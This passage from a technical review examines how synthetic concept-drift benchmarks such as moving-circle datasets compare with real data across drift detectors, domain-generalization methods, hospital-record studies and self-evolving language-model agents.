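2. Feed the input and this state to the dynamic encoder, which returns the dynamic code and a new hidden state.
3. Put the new state aside for the next domain.
4. Compute the static code from the input and draw the drift factor from its forecasting network.
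5. Apply the maskers and pass the results and the drift factor to the classifier.

At the end of a domain, SYNC replaces its old hidden states with the new ones, so when it reaches domain 22, its hidden states already contain information from the unlabelled inputs of domain 21. The network's weights never change, and the drift factor still comes from its forecast alone, as the label code does in LSSAE.

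The table lists what determines the prediction for an input x in domain 25.

| Method | Information used |
|---|---|
| Pooled training, IRM, CORAL | x |
| GI | x and the time |
| DRAIN | x and weights forecast from the source domains |
| LSSAE | x and a label code forecast from the source domains |
| SYNC | x, a drift factor forecast from the source domains, and a hidden state updated on inputs from domains 21 to 24 |

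Using unlabelled test inputs is legitimate. Zhu and colleagues point out that the first formulation of domain generalization, from 2011, let the classifier use the distribution of test inputs, and they recommend this distribution as metadata when nothing better is available. But using them moves SYNC somewhat closer to continuous domain adaptation, so a comparison with LSSAE tests the quality of the learned model and the value of the extra inputs together.

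The extra information is also limited. If the algorithm runs one input at a time, each new state comes from one input and one earlier state, so a prediction in domain 30 depends on only nine earlier target inputs, one from each of domains 21 to 29. That may be enough to locate a cloud of points that moves steadily across the plane, as in Circle. If the circle moves but the inputs don't, the hidden state can record little more than how many domains have passed. How much the extra information can help SYNC on Circle-Gradual, Circle-Abrupt and Circle-Noise therefore depends on whether the inputs move in those datasets.

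A control experiment would separate the two effects. Researchers could run the trained SYNC model twice on the same target domains, once with the normal updates and once with hidden states that a forecasting network generates without target inputs. SYNC already trains such a network for its dynamic code, so the second run would need no retraining. Any difference in accuracy would show how much the target inputs help. The second run would also show how well SYNC can predict domain 30 in advance. The published procedure cannot do this because it has to process the inputs of domains 21 to 29 first.

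## Comparisons in which labels keep arriving

Unlike the methods above, stream learners receive the true labels after predicting. Researchers who study them have long used circles and sine curves to measure how quickly a learner detects that its rule is out of date and how quickly it learns the new one.

### Predicting first, learning afterwards

Stream researchers usually score a learner by prequential ("predictive sequential") evaluation, which tests the learner on each new example before training it on that example.

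Suppose the centre of the circle jumps from (0.4, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5) after example 3, and examples come from only three places, A = (0.3, 0.5), B = (0.5, 0.6) and C = (0.7, 0.6). A very simple learner predicts the label it last received at the same place, and it has already received one label at each place when the sequence starts.

| Example | Place | Prediction | Label that then arrives | Result |
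|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | inside | inside | right |
| 2 | C | outside | outside | right |
| 3 | B | inside | inside | right |
| 4 | B | inside | inside | right |
| 5 | A | inside | outside | wrong |
| 6 | C | outside | inside | wrong |
| 7 | A | outside | outside | right |
| 8 | C | inside | inside | right |
| 9 | B | inside | inside | right |

The prequential accuracy is 7 out of 9, or 78 percent. The learner makes only one error at each place whose label changed. A classifier frozen before the jump would also have misclassified examples 7 and 8, and every later visit to A or C.

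### How FHDDM raises an alarm

Some stream learners just keep training and let new examples outweigh old ones. Others add a drift detector, a procedure that looks for signs of change and triggers the replacement of the old model. Pesaranghader and Viktor (2016), in *Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method for Evolving Data Streams*, introduced a detector called FHDDM that uses only the record of right and wrong predictions. It works as follows:

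1. After each prediction, put a 1 (right) or a 0 (wrong) into a window that holds the last n results.
2. Once the window is full, compute the share of 1s, μₜ.
3. Keep the highest share so far, μ_max.
4. If μ_max − μₜ ≥ ε, raise an alarm, empty the window and start again.

While the labelling rule stays the same, a learner should improve or stay level, so a clear fall below its best accuracy suggests that the rule has changed. The threshold ε comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean falls ε or more below its expected value is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to a small number δ gives

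ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

In *A Reservoir of Adaptive Algorithms for Online Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, Pesaranghader (2018) works through a case with n = 10 and δ = 0.2, which gives ε = 0.28. Seven of the first ten predictions are correct, so μ_max is 0.7. The rule changes after example 12. The share of correct predictions moves between 0.5 and 0.6, then drops to 0.4 at example 18. The gap from μ_max is then 0.3, which exceeds ε, so FHDDM raises an alarm six examples after the change.

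A gap of ε does not guarantee a drift, although the thesis claims that the inequality shows it does. The inequality covers the difference between one window's accuracy and its expected value. FHDDM instead compares the current window with the highest accuracy of any earlier window, which may be partly due to chance, and repeats the test after every example. It is therefore safer to treat δ as a sensitivity setting than as the probability of a false alarm.

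### Delay, false alarms and missed drifts

On a synthetic stream, the researcher knows when the rule changed and can therefore score the detector's alarms. Detection delay is the number of examples between the change and the alarm. The detector can also raise a false alarm when the rule has not changed, or miss a drift by raising no alarm. If an alarm comes after a set maximum delay, Pesaranghader counts it as false and the drift as missed.

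His SINE1 stream has 100,000 examples, and all labels reverse after every 20,000, which makes four jumps. He gave 10 percent of the examples a wrong label and set the maximum delay to 250. The classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. He compared FHDDM with several older detectors:

- DDM tracks the error rate p since the last alarm and its standard error s, and raises an alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, where p_min and s_min are the values at the lowest p + s so far.
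- EDDM tracks the distance between successive errors.
- ADWIN looks for a point that splits the recent results into two parts with clearly different means.
- Page-Hinkley adds up deviations from the running mean.

The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Detector | Delay | False alarms | Missed drifts (of 4) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHDDM, n = 25 | 41 | 0.10 | 0 | 87.1% |
| FHDDM, n = 100 | 48 | 0.43 | 0 | 87.1% |
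| ADWIN | 64 | 7.31 | 0 | 86.7% |
| DDM | 163 | 3.30 | 0.64 | 86.1% |
| Page-Hinkley | 229 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 86.5% |
| EDDM | 244 | 33.90 | 3.78 | 84.7% |

Page-Hinkley has nearly equal numbers of false alarms and missed drifts, and its average delay is close to the maximum allowed. Most of its false alarms are therefore probably late detections, each of which counts as both a false alarm and a miss. Its results might have looked fairly good if the maximum had been 400 instead of 250.

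DDM is slow because it averages the error rate over all examples since the last alarm. After 20,000 examples, a burst of errors hardly moves that average. If the error rate jumps from 13 to 87 percent, DDM's rule needs about 130 examples to trigger, which roughly matches the reported delay.

The accuracies are much closer together than the delays. Page-Hinkley takes 189 more examples than the faster FHDDM to detect each of four jumps, and each extra example with the old model adds about 0.74 errors. The total is about 560 extra errors in 100,000 predictions, or 0.6 percentage points, which is the gap in the table. Prequential accuracy over a long stream with few jumps is therefore not very sensitive to how fast a learner reacts.

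### Why noise causes false alarms

If the labels were clean and the classifier perfect, every FHDDM window would consist of 1s and there would be no false alarms. With 10 percent of labels wrong, a window of 25 contains 2.5 errors on average but sometimes many more. At δ = 0.01, eight errors are enough for an alarm if an earlier window had none, and about one window in 440 has that many. At δ = 0.000001, the setting in Pesaranghader's main experiments, an alarm requires 14 errors, which occur by chance in fewer than one window in 60 million.

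This protection delays detection. When Pesaranghader varied δ on SINE1 with a window of 25, the looser setting had a delay of 25 examples and 3.66 false alarms per run, while the stricter setting had a delay of 41 examples and no false alarms. Those runs reached 93 percent accuracy, which shouldn't be possible if 10 percent of the labels were wrong, so they probably contained less noise than the main experiments.

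### Detecting a circle that moves

The CIRCLES stream uses four circles in turn. The centre moves right from 0.2 to 0.8 while the radius grows from 0.15 to 0.30. At each of the three changes, examples from the old and new circles mix, following a sigmoid with a nominal width of 500 examples.

On this stream, the shorter window detected drifts later and missed more of them. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods*, report a delay of 423 examples and 0.78 missed drifts out of three for a window of 25, compared with a delay of 145 examples and 0.03 missed drifts for a window of 100.

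The thresholds suggest why. At δ = 0.000001, a window of 25 detects a change only if accuracy falls by at least 53 percentage points, and a window of 100 only if it falls by at least 26. The label reversal in SINE1 cuts a good classifier's accuracy from about 90 to 10 percent, far more than either threshold. If the inputs of CIRCLES cover the unit square evenly, as Pesaranghader writes, each change relabels only 14 to 19 percent of them, and accuracy falls by 11 to 15 percentage points. He also calls his streams balanced, but evenly spread inputs would not be, because the first circle covers just 7 percent of the square. If half of the examples lay inside the current circle, accuracy would fall by 23 to 32 percentage points. Both estimates are well below 53, so the window of 25 detects the change only when chance adds further errors.

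A later detector from the same group gives recent results more weight than older ones in the window. According to *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017), it had shorter delays than FHDDM on CIRCLES, while EDDM had the longest delays and the most false alarms.

### Drift size and chunk size

Labels can also arrive in batches. *Concept Drift Adaptation by Exploiting Historical Knowledge* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2017) presents DTEL, which has no drift detector and keeps up to 25 old decision trees. When a labelled chunk arrives, DTEL copies each old tree, keeps its splits, relabels its leaves from the new data and grows it further where necessary. The adapted trees then vote with a new one. This suits a circle whose radius changes, because splits that traced the old edge remain useful near the new one.

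The inputs of the paper's circle streams cover a square from −5 to 5 in both directions. In CIR200A the radius takes the values 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4, and in CIR200G each change in radius is half as large. The A and G presumably stand for abrupt and gradual, but the radius jumps in both streams. If all eight values occur, an average jump relabels 18 percent of the points in CIR200A and 9 percent in CIR200G. However, the paper gives 25 chunks between changes, which would leave room for only five values in a stream of 120 chunks. CIR500G has the same jumps as CIR200G but uses chunks of 500 examples instead of 200.

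| Method | CIR200A | CIR200G | CIR500G |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTEL | 84.8% | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| AUE2 | 82.2% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Learn++.NSE | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| SEA | 79.9% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| TIX | 79.0% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

Halving the jumps made almost no difference to DTEL but raised the scores of the other four methods by 1 to 4 points, with SEA gaining the most. SEA gives old, unaltered trees the same vote as new ones, so its score drops most when the old trees are badly wrong.

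At every step, Sun and colleagues generated two chunks under the same rule, trained on one and tested on the other. These scores are therefore not prequential, because no method had to classify examples from a new circle before receiving labels for it. A prequential test would have included the first chunk after each jump, which would have lowered scores on CIR200A by roughly one percentage point.

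### A good detector with the wrong classifier

*Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* (Zhao, Cai and Zhou, 2018) presents Condor, which combines old models with a drift detector, ADWIN. Condor trains a new model whenever ADWIN raises an alarm, or after 50 examples if there has been no alarm, and keeps the new model close to a weighted average of the old ones. After each label, it multiplies every model's weight by exp(−η · loss), where η is a step size, so models that fit the current rule soon have most of the weight.

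Zhao and colleagues tested Condor on a stream also called SEA, in which a straight boundary jumps sideways. Condor scored 86.7 percent with large jumps and 87.6 percent with smaller ones. On CIR500G it scored only 68.4 percent, against 84.8 percent for Learn++.NSE. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low score to the shape of the boundary, since Condor's models are linear. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the eight radii last equally long and 10 percent of labels are wrong, always answering "outside" would score about 66 percent, only slightly less than Condor did. The low score is therefore not evidence that Condor reacts badly to drift.

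Scores in the same comparison depend heavily on the protocol. DTEL scored 94.8 percent on the SEA stream with large jumps in its own paper and 80.5 percent in the Condor paper. Zhao and colleagues used an update period of 50 examples for every method, a quarter of DTEL's smallest chunk. The noise may also differ, because no method's expected accuracy can exceed 90 percent if a tenth of the test labels are wrong.

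### Looking at parameters instead of errors

Haug and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams*, propose ERICS, which treats each of the classifier's parameters as a random quantity with a mean and a variance. ERICS raises an alarm when these distributions change by more than a threshold. The threshold rises after an alarm, to allow for relearning, and then slowly falls.

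ERICS had an average delay of 28 batches over nine datasets, compared with 79 for ADWIN, 145 for FHDDM and 162 for DDM. Haug and Kasneci tuned ERICS for each dataset and left the other detectors at their default settings, so the gap probably overstates its advantage. They also found that DDM raised an alarm at almost every step on four datasets. A detector that raises an alarm at every step has no delay and misses no drift, so delays are hard to interpret without the number of false alarms.

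A detector's delay on one stream doesn't predict its delay on another either. FHDDM took 179 batches of 100, or nearly 18,000 examples, to detect drift on their version of SEA, but about 41 examples on SINE1. All these comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, and their rankings may not hold for newer detectors.

### Jumps, slow movement and fluctuation

The turning line shows how arriving labels change which drift is difficult. The three strategies without new labels all had an average error of 16.7 percent when the line jumped by 60 degrees at domain 26. If labels arrive instead, with 100 examples per domain, FHDDM can monitor the classifier's errors, here with a window of 100 and δ = 0.000001. A classifier that made no errors before the jump gets one in three predictions wrong after it. FHDDM raises an alarm at the 27th error, after about 81 examples, while domain 26 is still in progress.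 Those 27 errors are 2.7 percent of the 1,000 target examples, and relearning adds more. FHDDM detects the jump only by counting the errors that follow it, which requires labels.

Slow drift is harder for this detector to catch. If the line turns 3 degrees per domain and the learner retrains only after an alarm, the error takes about 16 domains to reach 27 percent. That is one reason to keep training between alarms, as the Hoeffding tree does.

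If the angle fluctuates independently from one domain to the next, responding to a correct alarm can hurt performance. By the time the learner has fitted the new angle, the next domain has a different one. A learner that discards its old data after every alarm nearly reuses the last domain's rule. Under such fluctuations, this does worse than ignoring the alarms and averaging over all past domains.

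## Whether synthetic results carry over to real data

He and colleagues ran SYNC and pooled training on the same seven datasets, so the gains on synthetic and real data can be compared directly. Circle and Sine are entirely artificial, and the rotated digits combine real handwriting with artificial drift. The other four datasets are real records: images from fixed traffic cameras (Caltran), the school portraits, the Italian electricity records (PowerSupply), and two years of articles from the news site Mashable (ONP), where the task is to predict how widely an article is shared.

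| Dataset | Pooled training | SYNC | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 49.9% | 84.7% | +34.8 | 69% |
| Sine | 63.0% | 76.1% | +13.1 | 35% |
| Rotated digits | 43.6% | 50.8% | +7.2 | 13% |
| Caltran | 66.3% | 72.2% | +5.9 | 18% |
| Portraits | 87.8% | 90.8% | +3.0 | 25% |
| PowerSupply | 71.0% | 71.7% | +0.7 | 2% |
| ONP | 65.9% | 65.6% | −0.3 | −1% |

The average gain over all seven datasets is 9.2 points, but Circle and Sine account for three quarters of it. On the four real datasets, the average gain is 2.3 points. However, percentage points understate the result on Portraits, where pooled training already gets most images right and SYNC removes a quarter of the remaining errors. The largest gain is on Circle, which has no concept drift because its circle never moves.

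The published Caltran average for pooled training is 66.3 percent, but the accuracies listed for the ten target domains average 63.8. The error is probably in domain 25, listed at 29.9 percent. A value of about 55 would give the published average, and two similar methods, Mixup and MLDG, score 54 and 55 there. The gain of 5.9 points is therefore probably right, but the published worst-domain accuracy of 29.9 percent is probably wrong. If so, SYNC's advantage on that measure is about 8 points, not 29.

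### Weak drift, irregular drift and other errors

ONP may contain little drift. Pooled training scores between 64 and 67 percent in each of the eight target months, and its score falls only two points from the first month to the last. Bai and colleagues gave a similar explanation for DRAIN's poor result on online news.

The gain on PowerSupply is small for a different reason. SYNC is more accurate than pooled training in eight of the ten target domains, by 1.9 points on average, but 5.8 points less accurate in domain 25 and 2.3 points less accurate in domain 26. In domain 25, pooled training reaches 86 percent, far above its usual 70. Whatever happened in that period suited a classifier that had not adapted, so following the drift reduced accuracy.

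Portraits is irregular in another way. Pooled training scores 75.5 percent on the first target domain, which covers about 1981 to 1984 if the 34 domains are equally long. It scores 93.4 percent on the portraits of the mid-1990s, although they are further in time from the training data. A circle moving at constant speed never produces this pattern. A partial return to older styles would explain it, but so would later photographs being easier to classify.

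Errors with other causes can also hide the effect of drift. The popularity of an article, unlike the class of a point in Circle, depends on many things that no dataset records, so even a classifier that followed every change would make many mistakes. He et al. report accuracies only for the target domains, so readers can't separate these mistakes from the effect of drift.

### Wild-Time and its comparison with pooled training

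*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison on five real datasets with six tasks. Four of the tasks are to predict gender from yearbook photos, land use from satellite images, the subject of news articles from headlines, and the field of scientific preprints from titles. The other two use hospital records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital and whether they will return within 15 days of discharge.

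In the main test, the model is trained on data from before a fixed date and tested on everything after it. Some of the older data is held out to measure accuracy within the training period. A second protocol moves the date forward step by step, updates the model each time and tests it on the next few periods.

The first two columns of numbers are for pooled training. The last column gives the best result from up to 12 other methods on the later data. All figures are percentages. Mortality is scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50.

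| Task | Training period | Later period | Best other method, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 (SWA) |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 (SWA) |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 (EWC) |
| Hospital mortality | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 (CORAL) |
| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 (mixup) |
| Preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 (EWC) |

On most tasks some method does better than pooled training, but it isn't the same method each time. EWC, which limits changes to network weights that mattered for earlier data, scores 5 points higher than pooled training on readmission and 4 higher on preprint titles, but 10 lower on satellite images and 11 lower on mortality. Choosing the right method for each task would require knowing the test results in advance. The gains are also uncertain, because the standard deviation of pooled training's score over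 three seeds is 6 points on the yearbook photos and 9 on mortality. Yao and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is consistently more robust than pooled training.

This 2022 comparison included 12 alternatives, which look for stable features, preserve old knowledge, average several versions of a network, or pre-train on unlabelled images. None of them forecasts how the labelling rule will change, so the comparison doesn't show whether GI, LSSAE or SYNC would have done better. The result has often been used as evidence against specialized methods in general, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion.

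The gap between the two periods also limits what any method can gain by following drift. If the gap is g points and a method closes a share f of it, then

gain = f · g

A method that closes 70 percent of a 50-point gap gains 35 points. On the satellite images, where the gap is 4 points, it would gain only 2.8. A method can therefore follow drift in real data as well as it follows a synthetic boundary and still show only a small gain. The formula attributes the whole gap to drift, which is approximate because some years may be harder to classify than others.

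Wild-Time cannot show how common harmful drift is, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop in performance. They also looked for gradual change, because models can extrapolate it more easily. Even so, accuracy on the yearbook photos did not fall steadily. It was higher for 1991 to 1996 than for 1981 to 1986, which matches the dip and recovery in Portraits.

Later benchmarks of tabular data produced similar results to Wild-Time. Helli and colleagues summarize three of them, WhyShift (22 methods tested), TableShift (19) and Wild-Tab (10). Methods designed for distribution shift did not consistently beat standard ones in any of the three. These benchmarks are only partly relevant to drift, because they cover differences between places and groups as well as change over time.

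### A model trained on synthetic drift

Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which Helli and colleagues trained only on randomly generated drift, provides more encouraging evidence. Given labelled rows from the earlier periods of a new table, it predicts the labels of later rows without further training. Fitting and prediction together take 10.9 seconds on average.

On the 18 test datasets, the model reached an average accuracy of 74.4 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the strongest rival, and an average AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.786. These averages combine ten real datasets with eight synthetic ones, so the same accuracy difference could come from a gain of 12.6 points on every synthetic dataset and none on the real ones. But Helli and colleagues state that the model outperformed all rivals on both groups.

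The baselines included the original TabPFN, which was trained on synthetic tables without drift. The two models share most of their design, so this comparison is more informative than one with unrelated classifiers. It suggests that training on synthetic drift helps with real drift.

That supports training on synthetic drift, which is different from testing on it. A training set with millions of drift paths is useful if some of them resemble the real one and the model can infer from the labelled rows which ones do. A benchmark with a single path is useful only if that path resembles the real one, so the success of Drift-Resilient TabPFN is no reason to trust a score on Circle-Gradual.

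### A simulated jump and two hospital systems

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, tested one method, ADAPT, on both simulated drift and hospital records. ADAPT hedges against change instead of extrapolating it:

1. Fit a separate linear classifier to each past period and to the current one.
2. Form weighted averages of their coefficients and keep those that still predict held-out current data reasonably well.
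3. Choose the coefficients whose worst loss over all the remaining averages is smallest.

The simulation has 15 periods and 100 input variables. The inputs keep the same distribution, while the coefficients of the labelling rule change slowly and also jump at period 8. Xiong and colleagues varied the size of this jump from zero to large. Models trained before the jump and tested after it did worst, and their accuracy fell as the jump grew. ADAPT's accuracy fell more slowly than that of the other methods.

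The simulation favours ADAPT, however, because the simulated coefficients evolve as weighted mixtures of earlier ones plus random shocks, and ADAPT assumes that future coefficients will lie close to such mixtures. The hospital records are a fairer test because nobody designed their drift.

They come from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and the task is to predict suicide attempts within a year of a visit by a patient with a mental health diagnosis. The records run from 2005 into the COVID-19 pandemic and include the switch from one diagnostic coding system, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10. Xiong and colleagues also tested the models on patients at Duke University's hospitals without retraining them. They measured ageing as the share of a model's advantage over guessing that it loses when it is Δ years old:

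loss(Δ) = (AUC of a new model − AUC of a model Δ years older) / (AUC of a new model − 0.5)

They average this loss over the available test years.

| Method | AUC, same year | AUC of older models on 2020 | The same at Duke | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.7% |
| Pooled training | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.770 | 18.0% |
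| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.2% |

TransGLM uses information from similar earlier years, and maximin optimizes for the worst past year. Maximin's accuracy declines least over time, mainly because it is low to begin with.

ADAPT came first in the simulation and in both hospital systems, so the main result carried over, but the ranking of the other methods changed. Pooled training consistently lagged on current data in the simulation, yet it came second on the hospital records, ahead of TransGLM and the model trained on the current year alone. A hospital using the simulation to choose among those three would have underrated pooled training, the simplest of them.

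### What a moving circle leaves out

There is also much more to estimate in a real problem such as the hospital one. A circle has three parameters, and 100 points are enough to locate it fairly well. Xiong and colleagues predicted suicide attempts, which are rare, from 103 clinical features plus age, gender and race. When they fitted each year separately, the coefficients of the ten most influential features had an average standard deviation of 0.179 between years, compared with 0.086 for ADAPT. Much of the apparent drift in the separate models may therefore be estimation error, and a method that extrapolated this error would be forecasting noise.

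Drifts in real data also overlap. The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 changed how doctors recorded diagnoses, and therefore the inputs. Xiong and colleagues cite the pandemic as an event that can change what determines suicide risk, and therefore the labelling rule. A model trained in 2014 and tested in 2020 is exposed to both changes, along with slower ones in the patient population, so a drop in its AUC does not show which change caused the drop.

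The class proportions in Caltran's traffic images follow a daily cycle because vehicles appear mostly by day. Pooled training reaches about 89 percent in domains 26, 29 and 32 and no more than 61 percent in the others, so a day probably spans three domains. Two of the tested methods, MMD and AndMask, have almost identical scores throughout, between 92 and 94 percent in those three domains and as low as 29 percent elsewhere, as if both always predicted the same class. They still score higher than SYNC in the three domains. A classifier given the time of day could adjust for the cycle, but one that extrapolated from the latest change would often adjust in the wrong direction.

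Even training labels can arrive late. Whether a patient attempts suicide within a year of a visit is unknown until that year is over, so a hospital cannot finish labelling its 2019 visits before the end of 2020. The same-year scores in the table therefore come from a model that no hospital could have had at the time. A method for evolving domains can still work with late labels, but it must forecast further ahead because the most recent labelled domain is already old. In Circle, the five validation domains between training and test have a similar effect.

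Successive examples in real streams also tend to resemble each other. Souza and colleagues discuss the Electricity dataset, a popular test for stream learners that records whether the price in New South Wales rises or falls relative to its recent average. Indrė Žliobaitė showed in 2013 that repeating the previous label gives the right answer about 85 percent of the time. Many learners with drift detectors do no better. A learner that does well on this dataset may have learned only that prices tend to stay high or low for a while. Circle generators draw their points independently, so the previous label doesn't help predict the next one.

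Dependence also makes published error bars too small. If the errors on successive examples have a correlation r that fades geometrically with distance, n examples contain as much information about accuracy as

n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, a thousand hourly records count as 333, and a standard error of 1.4 points becomes 2.4. He and colleagues give ± values of about 1.4 for single domains of PowerSupply. Dependence of this strength would make the gain of 0.7 points even harder to distinguish from chance.

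### Known drift in real data

Injecting drift into real data is a compromise between a generator and a historical record. The inputs are as complex as in practice, but the researcher knows when and how they change. Rotating images of digits is an early example.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitoring system, Drift2Act, on artificial drift episodes built from the original dataset. The system tracks how far recent inputs have moved from earlier ones, how uncertain the classifier has become, and how well the classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It learns which of these signals accompany covariate shift, concept drift and changes limited to a subgroup. It then estimates which kind of change is under way and chooses a response, such as recalibrating or retraining.

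These estimates are only as good as the resemblance between artificial and real drift. The first two signals don't use labels, so a change confined to the labelling rule can escape them. Drift2Act therefore has a second safeguard. It requests labels for n randomly chosen recent examples, measures the error rate among them and adds a margin:

upper bound = measured error rate + margin(n, δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate in the recent window never exceeds this bound. If the bound is above a chosen limit, the system stops acting on its own predictions and hands cases to someone else. For a single check with 100 labels and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 12 percentage points, and a margin that holds at all times has to be wider.

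This guarantee depends on random sampling, not on the artificial episodes, so it holds even if real drift looks nothing like them. It makes sense to use synthetic drift to help guess the cause and real labels to decide whether the system is safe to use, but the labels still have to arrive soon enough to reflect current conditions. Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no safety violations on a synthetic stream and two collections of real images, Camelyon17 and DomainNet. These collections group their images by hospital and by visual style, respectively, so turning them into a stream means imposing an order on the images.

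*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies synthetic drift to language-model agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent rewrites its instructions, memory or control code after finding out whether it succeeded. Chen and colleagues arranged tasks from existing benchmarks in blocks of 50 and changed something at each boundary: the database the agent queries (topic drift), the way it should respond (workflow drift), or the whole environment (domain drift). The agents aren't told when a new block begins.

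All three methods improved accuracy on average. GEPA, which rewrites part of the agent's instructions, finished 3.7 points above the unmodified agent. But the best method depended on the kind of drift. GEPA did best under domain drift, gaining 6.2 points, but lost 1.7 points under topic drift. ReasoningBank, which retrieves notes on earlier tasks, was the only method that did not lose accuracy under topic drift, and it gained just 0.3 points. Most groups had 50 test tasks, so such small differences are weak evidence for a ranking.

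In the first block of the workflow stream, some requests lack necessary information, and the agent should ask for it. In the second, the requests are complete, and asking is a mistake. One fixed rule, to ask only when something is missing, would handle both blocks, so despite its name the stream is closer to covariate shift than to concept drift of the moving-circle kind. GEPA still gained 15.5 points on the first kind of task and then lost 13 of them during the second block. Chen and colleagues attribute such losses to edits that apply to every task. The stream exposed a weakness in how the agent stores what it learns, which a benchmark based on a circle with two coordinates could not have done.

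### Claims that a synthetic test can support

A synthetic test can show whether a method follows a particular drift path. If a method keeps up with a boundary that moves steadily over ten unseen domains, it is capable of that kind of extrapolation under those conditions. If it fails even though the true rule is simple and the labels are clean, a general claim that it handles gradual drift is wrong. Because the path is known, researchers can also look for the speed or jump size at which a method fails. Historical records rarely allow this, since each contains only one history.

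Failures on synthetic data are most likely to carry over to real data when the method's structure causes them. For example, a label code that can only raise or lower a threshold cannot represent a sliding boundary in any dataset. A failure caused by too few points or poorly chosen hyperparameters is much weaker evidence about how the method will perform on other data.

Rankings carry over less reliably. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the order of the 21 methods on Circle has a rank correlation of 0.58 with their order by average accuracy on the four real datasets (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation). This probably overstates how well Circle would predict the order on new data, because researchers tend to publish methods that do well on the usual benchmarks. Some methods change rank considerably, such as CTOT, which falls from fourth on Circle to sixteenth on the real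 datasets, and iDAG, which rises from seventeenth to sixth.

The size of a gain carries over least of all. The table shows gains over pooled training in percentage points.

| Method | Circle | Average of the four real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SYNC | +34.8 | +2.3 |
| SDE-EDG | +31.6 | +1.6 |
| MMD-LSAE | +29.6 | +1.7 |
| CTOT | +25.3 | −0.3 |
| LSSAE | +23.9 | +1.4 |
| iDAG | −0.9 | +1.2 |

iDAG, which gains nothing on Circle, does almost as well on the real data as LSSAE, which gains 24 points there. Anyone who needs to know what a method would add in a particular hospital or power company has to test it on that organization's own history. Xiong and colleagues' procedure is a good model for this: they trained on one past year after another and measured how each model performed on the years that followed.
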